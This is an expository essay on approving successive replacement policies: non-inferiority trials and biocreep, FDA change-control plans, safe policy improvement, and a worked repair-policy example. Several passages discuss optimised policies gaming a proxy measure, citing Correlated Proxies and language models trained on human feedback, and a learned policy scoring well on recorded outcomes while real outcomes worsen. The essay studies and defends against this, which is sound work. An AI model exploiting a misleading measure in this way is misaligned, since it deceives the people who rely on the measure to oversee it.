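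Odem-Davis and Fleming found a greater risk in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015). They considered diseases such as pneumonia, where a new antibiotic does harm if it is much less effective than the best existing one, even if it beats placebo. By this stricter criterion, the risk of approving inadequate drugs could be great even when the standard drug's effect stayed constant. They recommend comparing each new drug with the best available treatment. The stricter criterion suits the company better, because beating a restart is not enough to justify an override.

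### Updates to medical software

Software is much easier to replace than a drug, so small losses can accumulate faster. In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) looked for automatic rules that could approve updates to medical prediction software without letting it deteriorate. They assumed that a manufacturer might propose any update, including a harmful one, and choose it after seeing all earlier results.

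They first define which updates are acceptable. Imagine every possible model as a point, with an arrow from model f to model f′ if f′ would be an acceptable replacement for f. Feng and colleagues call this an acceptability graph. An arrow exists if no measure of performance falls by more than its margin and at least one improves:

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every measure k, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one

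Here m_k(f) is the score of model f on measure k, and ε_k is the margin for that measure. For software that detects a disease, the measures could be sensitivity and specificity, each with a margin of 5 points.

Two acceptable updates in a row can produce an unacceptable one:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| After the first update | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| After the second update | 88.75% | 88.75% |

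Each update lowers one score by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the two measures switch roles with each update. After two updates the model is worse on both measures, so there is no arrow from the original to the final model. Eight updates of this kind would lower both scores by 5 points.

With only one measure, the definition requires an improvement every time. The company could add cost per report as a second measure and accept a cheaper challenger whose resolution rate is up to 5 points lower. Biocreep could then happen again, because each model can be slightly cheaper and resolve slightly fewer reports than the last.

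### Limiting the number of bad approvals

Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with at least one model approved earlier. This definition counts both false passes and gradual decline as errors. Their first rule, BAC ("bad approval count"), limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent rounds.

BAC compares each candidate with every previously approved model, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails. This procedure, called gate-keeping, does not need a stricter threshold to account for the extra comparisons. If a candidate is unacceptable compared with the third model, for example, it can be approved only if it passes that test by mistake, and the probability of this is at most the test's error rate. However, the extra comparisons make it harder for a good candidate to pass.

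BAC handles the growing number of candidates with an error budget, which was 0.2 over a window of 15 rounds in the simulations. Testing a candidate at an error rate of 1% uses 0.01 of the budget, and that 0.01 becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Statisticians call this kind of accounting alpha-investing. Without a window, a rule would have to use ever smaller error rates, and eventually it could hardly approve anything.

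The budget is fairly generous, allowing up to a 20% chance of a bad approval in any window, or about two bad approvals over 150 rounds. Every bad approval counts the same, whether the new model is slightly too weak or disastrous, so severe harm would still need its own test.

The second rule, BABR (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios"), rewards real progress. A model becomes a benchmark when a test shows that it is superior to the previous benchmark. The error rates of recent tests then have to satisfy

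(sum of error rates in the window) / (1 + number of new benchmarks in the window) ≤ 0.2

One new benchmark raises the permitted sum from 0.2 to 0.4, and three raise it to 0.8. A similar limit applies to mistaken benchmarks. If the denominator counted all approvals, a manufacturer could inflate it by switching back and forth between two models that are acceptable replacements for each other. Counting benchmarks instead prevents this, because each one has to be better than the last. But BABR tolerates more bad approvals during periods of fast improvement.

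### Five simulations

Feng and colleagues compared these rules with two simpler ones that use an error rate of 5% for every test. One compares each candidate with the latest approved model, and the other compares it with the original model. They also included a rule that approves every candidate and one that never replaces the original model.

The first simulation used updates like those in the table above, which lose more on one measure than they gain on the other. Comparing each update with the latest model consistently led to biocreep, and the final models had clearly lower sensitivity and specificity than the original. BAC and BABR controlled the decline.

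In the second, proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. Comparing with the original model gave the worst results. Once the software had improved well beyond the original, an update much worse than the current version could still pass, so this rule behaved almost like approving everything. Comparing with the latest model did best, slightly ahead of BAC and BABR, because its tests were less strict.

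In the third simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset, as is common. Performance rose and then levelled off. All the rules that allowed updates did about equally well on average over time. A strict rule might miss a small improvement, but a later model would combine several improvements and pass easily. BABR found few benchmarks and behaved much like BAC.

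Strict rules were a bigger disadvantage in the fourth simulation, where each proposed model was 4 points better on both measures than the latest approved one, so missing an update delayed all later progress. At the end, BABR's models were on average 4 points, or one update, behind those chosen by comparison with the latest model. BABR did better than BAC here because the new benchmarks enlarged its budget.

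In the last simulation, performance rose and fell over time, and the proposed models were always worse than the current one on average. If the current and proposed models rose and fell together, BAC and BABR still controlled their error rates. If one model was at its best when the other was at its worst, both rules performed poorly, because a bad update could look superior during the test. The same could happen with fault reports. If some faults are common only in winter, a challenger that handles them well could pass a winter trial and do worse than the old policy for the rest of the year. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking the scores of all earlier models to check that their ranking stays stable.

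### Why policies are harder to test than predictions

Feng and colleagues exclude software that affects the outcomes it is judged on, for example by recommending treatments. Policies affect their outcomes in this way, so applying BAC or BABR to overrides goes beyond what the paper establishes.

The difference also affects how much data the comparisons need. If a program only predicts whether a patient has a disease, the manufacturer can run every past version on the same patients and compare all the predictions with the same diagnosis. But a machine can receive only one first repair, so each report shows the result of only one choice. To compare a challenger with five earlier policies in a live trial, the company would have to divide the reports among six policies. At 565 reports each, that takes 3,390 reports, instead of the 1,130 needed to compare two policies. Old records can replace some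 of these comparisons, but only if conditions have stayed the same or the records support off-policy evaluation.

### Repeated safe policy improvement

Safe policy improvement has the same weakness if each accepted policy becomes the next baseline. The bound below follows from the definition of the guarantee and does not come from a study of biocreep. Let π₀ be the original baseline and π_k the policy after k rounds. Each round guarantees

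V(π_k) ≥ V(π_{k−1}) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ

If the guarantee holds in every round, the losses add up to at most kζ. The probability that it fails at least once is at most kδ, as in Thomas's correction, so

V(π_k) ≥ V(π₀) − kζ, with probability at least 1 − kδ

With ζ at 5 points and δ at 0.05, six rounds guarantee only that the total loss is at most 30 points, with probability at least 70%. The actual result may be much better, particularly if each round finds a real improvement, but the guarantee still allows a policy as bad as a restart.

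Controlling δ takes much less data than controlling ζ. The company could allow an error rate of 2.5% in the first round and halve it in each round after that. The total would then stay below 5% however many rounds it ran. With an ordinary large-sample test, the tenth round would need only about 3.6 times as much data as a test at 5%. Dividing the slack ζ by ten, however, requires 100 times as much data.

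The company can avoid the kζ term without shrinking the slack by keeping the floor in High-Confidence Policy Improvement fixed at 5 points below the original baseline's performance. Every correctly accepted policy is then at most 5 points worse than the original, even after 100 rounds, although the error probabilities still add up across rounds.

### What should the next challenger be compared with?

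Suppose the engineers' rules resolve 90% of reports. A learned policy replaced them and raised the rate to 96%, and then a cheaper policy replaced that one and resolves 92%. The table shows the lowest rate at which another challenger would be acceptable under different acceptance criteria, assuming a margin of 5 percentage points and no measurement error.

| Comparison | Lowest acceptable rate now | Lowest possible rate after many replacements |
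|---|---|---|
| Non-inferior to the current policy | 87% | No useful limit |
| Non-inferior to the original rules | 85% | 85% |
| Non-inferior to every past policy | 91% | 91% |
| Superior to the current policy | Above 92% | Above 92% |

Comparing every challenger with the original rules puts a firm limit on the total decline, but it still allows the company to lose everything it has gained over those rules. The original rules may also become outdated. If newer machines reduce the rules' resolution rate to 80%, a challenger that resolves 75% would be acceptable. The company can guard against this by setting an absolute minimum resolution rate as well as a relative margin.

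Keeping the original rules in service for a small share of reports is affordable. A company with 100,000 reports a year could randomly assign 5% of them to the rules, which would measure the rules' current resolution rate to within about 0.8 points. If the learned policy resolves 96% of reports and the rules resolve 90%, this would cause about 300 extra failures a year, or $12,000 in technicians' visits. Using the less reliable rules this way would not be acceptable where each failure could injure someone.

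Comparing the challenger with all past policies also protects later gains. When there is only one outcome, this is the same as comparing it with the best past policy, since a challenger at most 5 points worse than the best is at most 5 points worse than any other. The company doesn't know for certain which policy was best, but it can keep the two or three strongest candidates and test the challenger against them. It should use new reports for this test, because choosing policies by their old scores favours those that got lucky.

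A total loss budget is hard to use because it can require very large samples. To allow ten replacements and lose at most 5 points altogether, the company could give each replacement a margin of half a point. By the earlier formula, each test would then need about 56,000 reports per policy.

Adding up the measured differences between successive policies takes less data, but the uncertainty grows with every replacement. Suppose each comparison has 565 reports per policy and shows no difference. The lower end of the 95% interval for the total change is −3.5 points after one replacement, −4.9 after two and −6.1 after three. After the third replacement, the interval extends past the 5-point limit even though no test has found a loss. The true total change would be somewhat worse than these figures, because challengers that pass tend to have had lucky results.

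If the company already knows which versions it wants to try, it can test them together. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this for the length of a treatment. A series of ordinary trials might shorten the treatment step by step, with each accepted length becoming the reference for the next. Testing all the lengths in a single trial avoids biocreep because every length is compared with the same reference. The company could test a large, a medium and a small model against the engineers' rules in the same way, but it could not include models that nobody has built yet.

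Requiring every challenger to show superiority prevents permitted losses from adding up, but it rules out cheaper policies that are only slightly worse. A compromise is to accept non-inferior challengers for a while, then require a superiority test against the last benchmark before accepting any more. Between superiority tests, challengers would still have to be compared with a fixed reference to limit the total loss.

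Feng and colleagues found that automatic rules cannot control errors indefinitely without missing many improvements. They suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years while an automatic rule handles the updates in between. For the fault reports, the experts could also check what the tests leave out, such as whether repairs last and whether the mix of machines has changed.

For most overrides, the best combination seems to be a permanent comparison with the original baseline, a second comparison with the best policy so far, and a limit on the number of replacements between reviews. Lev and colleagues similarly propose basing margins for migraine drugs partly on the established drug's own placebo-controlled trials. This approach would help the company notice if its baseline had lost its advantage over a restart. It would not be enough alone, because a 5-point margin stays below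 that advantage until the baseline has fallen to 65%.

### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* explained that the agency had typically approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. It proposed that manufacturers describe in advance the changes they might make after approval and how they would test them. Feng and colleagues wrote their paper in response because the proposal did not specify a testing procedure.

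The FDA now calls such an arrangement a predetermined change control plan. Once the agency authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again for each one. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise these plans, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

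Many medical devices reach the US market after their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If a device has changed under a plan, Section 515C allows only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes to serve as a predicate. This fixed reference keeps a series of automatic updates from lowering the standard for a competitor's product. The protection is incomplete because a newly cleared device can become the predicate for the next one.

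Under the 2024 guidance, a manufacturer updating a single product should compare the modified device with the unmodified one for each planned modification, and assess the combined effect of all the modifications. This is close to the fixed original reference in the table above and has the same weakness, since a product that has improved a great deal could lose much of that improvement and still compare well with its original version. The manufacturer proposes the statistical tests and acceptance criteria in its plan, so it would also choose whether to use an error budget like BAC's.

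Reusing test data can also raise a model's scores without improving its real performance. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, which describes a research project that began in 2020, notes that it may be impractical to assemble a new dataset for every minor update. The project therefore aimed to develop a way of approving updates with a central benchmark that manufacturers use repeatedly. Without special precautions, a developer who sees the result of each test can gradually fit the model to the benchmark. BAC and BABR avoid this by using only data collected after the manufacturer has proposed the update. The fault-report company can easily do the same, because new reports arrive every day.

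## What the two kinds of guarantee promise

When their settings match, a non-inferiority test limits the probability of the same mistake as High-Confidence Policy Improvement, which checks a candidate policy on held-out records. Drug regulators and reinforcement learning researchers developed the two methods separately and describe them in different terms. The methods also differ in the evidence they use and in the errors they can miss.

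### The same claim in two notations

Hemerik gives the comparison of a new policy with a standard one as an example of non-inferiority testing. The null hypothesis is

V(challenger) − V(baseline) ≤ −M

If this is true, the test approves the challenger with probability at most α.

In High-Confidence Policy Improvement, the user chooses a floor, and the method returns a policy that performs below it with probability at most δ. If the floor is V(baseline) − ζ, the mistake is to return a policy for which

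V(challenger) − V(baseline) < −ζ

If ζ = M and δ = α, the two claims differ only when the challenger is worse than the baseline by exactly M. Both are one-sided, since neither limits how much better the challenger may be.

The match is exact only if the company knows V(baseline). Suppose each policy handles 565 reports, and the company sets the floor 5 points below the baseline's observed rate, treating that rate as the true one. A challenger that is truly 5 points worse then passes about 6.7% of the time instead of 2.5%. Cho et al. and Sawarni et al. avoid this error by testing the difference between the policies directly.

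Neither guarantee gives the probability that an approved challenger is good. If 90 of 100 challengers are exactly 5 points worse than the baseline and the other 10 match it, about two of the bad ones and eight of the good ones will pass a test with 565 reports per policy. Roughly a fifth of the approved challengers are bad, even though the test meets its guarantee.

### Where the guarantees differ

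| | Non-inferiority trial | High-Confidence Policy Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tolerance | A judgement about acceptable loss (M2), capped by the baseline's proven advantage (M1) | Any floor the user chooses |
| Null policy | Determines M1 and can serve as a third arm | Not used |
| Data | New cases, assigned at random, some of which the challenger handles | Old records, usually of the baseline's work |
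| Error control | Usually approximate, and accurate in large samples | Exact with the concentration inequality, approximate with the t-test or bootstrap |
| Assumptions | The baseline still has its past advantage over the null policy | The future resembles the records, the action probabilities are known, and the baseline sometimes takes the challenger's actions |
| Result of a failed test | The baseline stays, and the interval shows how large the loss could be | "No solution found", so the baseline stays |

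The source of the tolerance matters because High-Confidence Policy Improvement doesn't prevent a careless choice. A user could set ζ to 35 points, and the method could then certify a policy that does worse than restarting every machine. With SPIBB, which keeps the baseline's behaviour where records are scarce, users often don't choose ζ. Engelen and colleagues explain that users usually fix δ and the number of records required, then calculate the possible loss. A trial's designers instead choose the acceptable loss first, then work out how much data they need.

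AI researchers who run non-inferiority tests do not always follow the medical practice. *ETA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use tools, set its margin to the largest difference in comparisons that should not have changed the agent's decisions. Hou and colleagues used 1.25 times the baseline's run-to-run standard deviation when they had five baseline rounds. Their multiplier shrinks as rounds are added and would be about 2 with two rounds, so the tolerated loss depends on the number of baseline rounds. Comparisons that should show no effect are still useful for detecting false differences, and testing a deliberately weakened policy shows whether the comparison misses real ones.

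Most reinforcement learning theory leaves out the null policy and tends to measure performance against the best possible policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that such results cannot distinguish a policy that helps less than it could from one that does harm. They use the value obtained with no agent deployed as the dividing line. To measure how bad a harmful outcome is, they add a second, usually much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. They then express a loss as a share of the distance between the two points, much as M2 is often a share of M1, though this is only an analogy because the paper is about misaligned AI, not drug trials. For the fault reports, "no agent" could mean the engineers' rules or a restart, depending on what would happen without the learned model.

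Safe policy improvement can include a null policy if someone has tested one. The field experiment behind *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* compared judges who saw the risk assessment with judges who didn't. The paper's 2021 version shows how to use such an experiment to look for a policy that is safe relative to providing no assessment.

High-Confidence Policy Improvement offers the stronger guarantee on error control in principle. Thomas and colleagues checked their three bounds on 100,000 simulated datasets for each sample size, drawn from a skewed distribution like the one that importance weights often produce. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the concentration inequality never failed. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and rose towards it as samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% throughout. In practice, the exact guarantee is easy to lose. The version that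 Thomas and colleagues recommend for repeated improvement reuses old test records, and its guarantee is strict only until the first change of policy.

The claim that the challenger beats the null policy rests partly on historical data, so a trial's error rate for that claim also depends on how those data are treated. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) evaluates methods in two ways, either treating the historical data as fixed or averaging over the results that the historical trials might have had. A method can look stricter under one evaluation than under the other.

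A failed test of either kind is weak evidence against the challenger. In *Stateful CARS*, four of six variants of an AI agent failed only because the intervals were wider than the margin. Running the same 15 tasks six times gave 90 pairs of runs, but much less information than 90 separate tasks would have given.

### The case for using records

A trial has to let the challenger act, whereas a check on existing records exposes nobody to it. If a challenger resolves 76% of reports instead of 90%, giving it 565 reports leaves about 79 more machines broken and costs roughly $3,200 in technicians' visits. The company can afford that, but a hospital might not be able to accept the equivalent.

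Safe policy improvement can also build the policy that it tests. *SNPL* (2025) applies it to an experiment on text messages with two outcomes, delivery cost and user retention. The researchers had 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 observations for selecting and evaluating them. A live trial with 565 separate cases for each candidate would have needed almost 1.7 million cases. Researchers can evaluate many candidates on the same records because each observation is relevant to every policy that might have taken the recorded action.

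Even when new data are necessary, running the challenger unchanged may be an inefficient way to collect them. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) designs a separate data-collection policy, subject to a safety constraint, and points out that following the new policy is not always the best way to compare it with a baseline. The company, for example, would learn more from reports on which the rules and the challenger disagree.

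### The case for a randomised trial

Random assignment balances the groups even on factors that nobody recorded. If the company uses records instead, it has to assume it knows why the baseline chose each repair. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) gives a way to judge how much depends on this assumption, by calculating how strong a hidden factor would have to be to move the confidence limit to the margin.

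Suppose the records suggest that the challenger fails at most 1.2 times as often as the baseline, and the margin is 1.5 times. A hidden factor could close the gap if it distorted the comparison by 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. By the standard formula for such calculations, known as E-values, its association with both the choice of repair and the chance of failure would have to be at least

1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) = 1.8

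An unrecorded fault could therefore be enough if it made failure 1.8 times as likely and was 1.8 times as common among machines that received one of the repairs. That is not a large effect, so the company should not rely on these records alone unless the baseline's choices were random.

A trial also doesn't require a list of states, action probabilities or past examples of the challenger's repairs. If conditions change during a trial, they usually change for both groups, a protection that old records lack. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes approximate when conditions shift, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. Both methods must still assume that conditions after approval will resemble those in the data.

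Another advantage of the clinical trial tradition is that researchers routinely ask whether a comparison could have shown a difference. Since 1985, US drug regulations have called for this assessment whenever a trial is meant to show that two drugs are similar. The reason, which the FDA quotes, is that similarity can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective".

### Does safe policy improvement need assay sensitivity?

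High-Confidence Policy Improvement requires a high lower bound on the challenger's performance. Noisy or scarce records reduce that bound, so careless record-keeping of this kind favors keeping the baseline.

But scrambled records can produce a false pass in this check, just as they can in a non-inferiority trial. If a software error makes every repair appear to succeed 90% of the time, a challenger that resolves nothing will pass with a slack of 5 points once there are enough records, though it will rarely pass with no slack.

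Removing the slack does not help if the recorded outcome measures the wrong thing, because V in the guarantee is the average of whatever the records count as success. If a repair counts as successful when the report is closed, the guarantee applies to closed reports and can hold even if the machines stay broken.

Checking the outcome measure on the baseline's past work may not reveal that the measure will stop tracking the real goal under a new policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies measures that track the goal well under an existing policy. In a traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten commutes and the measure was average vehicle speed. The two were correlated under ordinary human driving, but a policy trained to maximise speed broke the correlation and made commutes worse than under the original policy. The same happened in tests on pandemic control,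 blood glucose control and language models trained on human feedback.

Here safe policy improvement has a weakness that a drug trial, which tests an existing drug, does not. An algorithm that searches for the policy with the best recorded outcomes will tend to find the cases where those outcomes are misleading. Laidlaw and colleagues reduce this danger by penalising policies that reach situations or take actions that are rare under the original policy. They prove a lower limit on the improvement in the real goal, but this limit depends on how closely the measure and the goal are correlated, which can't be known without observing the real goal in at least some cases.

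Measuring several outcomes, as in *SNPL*, also helps, but only with harms that someone has thought to record. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) offers a closer counterpart to assay sensitivity. In one experiment on the Mountain Car simulation, the researchers trained policies to perform worse than the existing one, to see whether the safety check would reject them. The check became less safe as they relaxed its confidence requirement. This experiment tests the statistics well, but it cannot reveal a bad outcome measure, because the researchers used the same measure to make the policies worse and to judge them.

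Safe policy improvement therefore needs an equivalent of assay sensitivity. The company should run the check on a policy it already knows is worse from another source, such as technicians who inspect the machines, and confirm that the recorded outcomes show the loss.

### A combined procedure for the fault reports

The company can use records to limit the risk of a trial, then use the trial to check what the records missed. This joint procedure is an extrapolation from the drug and reinforcement learning literatures, neither of which includes one.

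Suppose the engineers' rules assign one of three repairs at random: a reset for 80% of machines, a software reinstall for 10% and a quick patch for 10%. A repair is recorded as successful if the machine starts afterwards, which happens 92% of the time with each repair. But 20% of patched machines start and then fail again within a week, so patches resolve only 72% of the reports they are used on. Across all three repairs, the rules resolve 90% of reports.

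Both learned models are cheaper than the rules. The good challenger reinstalls on 80% of machines and resets the rest, for a true resolution rate of 92%. The bad one patches 80% and resets the rest, for a true rate of 76%. The margin is 5 points. The table shows typical results, with 95% intervals for the difference from the rules.

| Stage | Good challenger (truly 92%) | Bad challenger (truly 76%) |
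|---|---|---|
| Screen on 2,000 records | Passes: −2.8 to +2.8 | Passes: −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Override 5% of reports for a month | Continues: no accidents | Continues: no accidents |
| Randomised test, machines checked after a week | Passes: −0.5 to +4.5 | Fails: −17.2 to −10.8 |
| Keep the original rules as a reference | Takes over, with the rules still handling 5% of reports | Does not reach this stage |

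The first stage uses the records to decide whether a live test is worthwhile. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) similarly uses data from past randomised experiments to decide whether a company should deploy a policy that keeps learning. For the fault reports, the company predicts each repair's success rate and applies importance weights only to the prediction errors. Both challengers appear to match the rules, because the records do not include later failures of patched machines. This stage would reject a challenger whose most frequent repair often left machines unable to start. It would also, by chance, reject about 6% of challengers as good as the one here.

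In the second stage, the challenger handles a random 400 of the month's 8,000 reports. The bad challenger leaves about 56 more machines broken than the rules would have, compared with 1,120 more if it had handled all 8,000. If none of the 400 reports leads to an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, so this stage can reveal frequent accidents but not rare ones.

A fixed share is safer here than a share calculated from the records. Conformal Policy Control caps how far the system may follow the challenger, but at a tolerance of 13% (the rules' recorded failure rate plus 5 points), it would have set no cap on the bad challenger. That is because it would have estimated losses from the same records, in which patches fail no more often than other repairs.

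The third stage assigns 1,000 reports each to the rules, the challenger and a weakened version of the rules that restarts one in six machines at random. The company knows from an earlier comparison, in which technicians checked the machines after a week, that a restart resolves 60% of reports. The weakened version should therefore score 5 points below the rules. But a restart gets 86% of machines running at first, so on the records' measure the weakened version scores only about 1 point lower, with an interval from −3.4 to +1.4. A policy known to be 5 points worse would have passed as non-inferior, so the measure is unfit for judging any challenger.

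The company then checks the same machines after a week. The weakened version now loses 5 points, with an interval from −7.9 to −2.1, so the comparison can detect a loss of the size that matters. The good challenger passes and the bad one fails. The trial plan has to name this second measure in advance, or the company could keep changing measures until its preferred challenger passed. Testing the weakened version before the challenger handles any reports would be better still, because that comparison doesn't involve the challenger. The company could not have done this with the records, which contain no restarts.

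The two earlier stages mainly reduce the number of machines exposed to challengers that the records can rule out. They do not increase the chance of approving a bad one, since it must still pass the randomised test.

In the last stage, the good challenger takes over, but the original rules still handle a random 5% of reports. The company compares each later challenger with the rules and with the best policy so far, again using checks after a week. If the developers retrain the bad challenger to avoid patches, it starts again at the first stage, and its randomised test has to use new reports.
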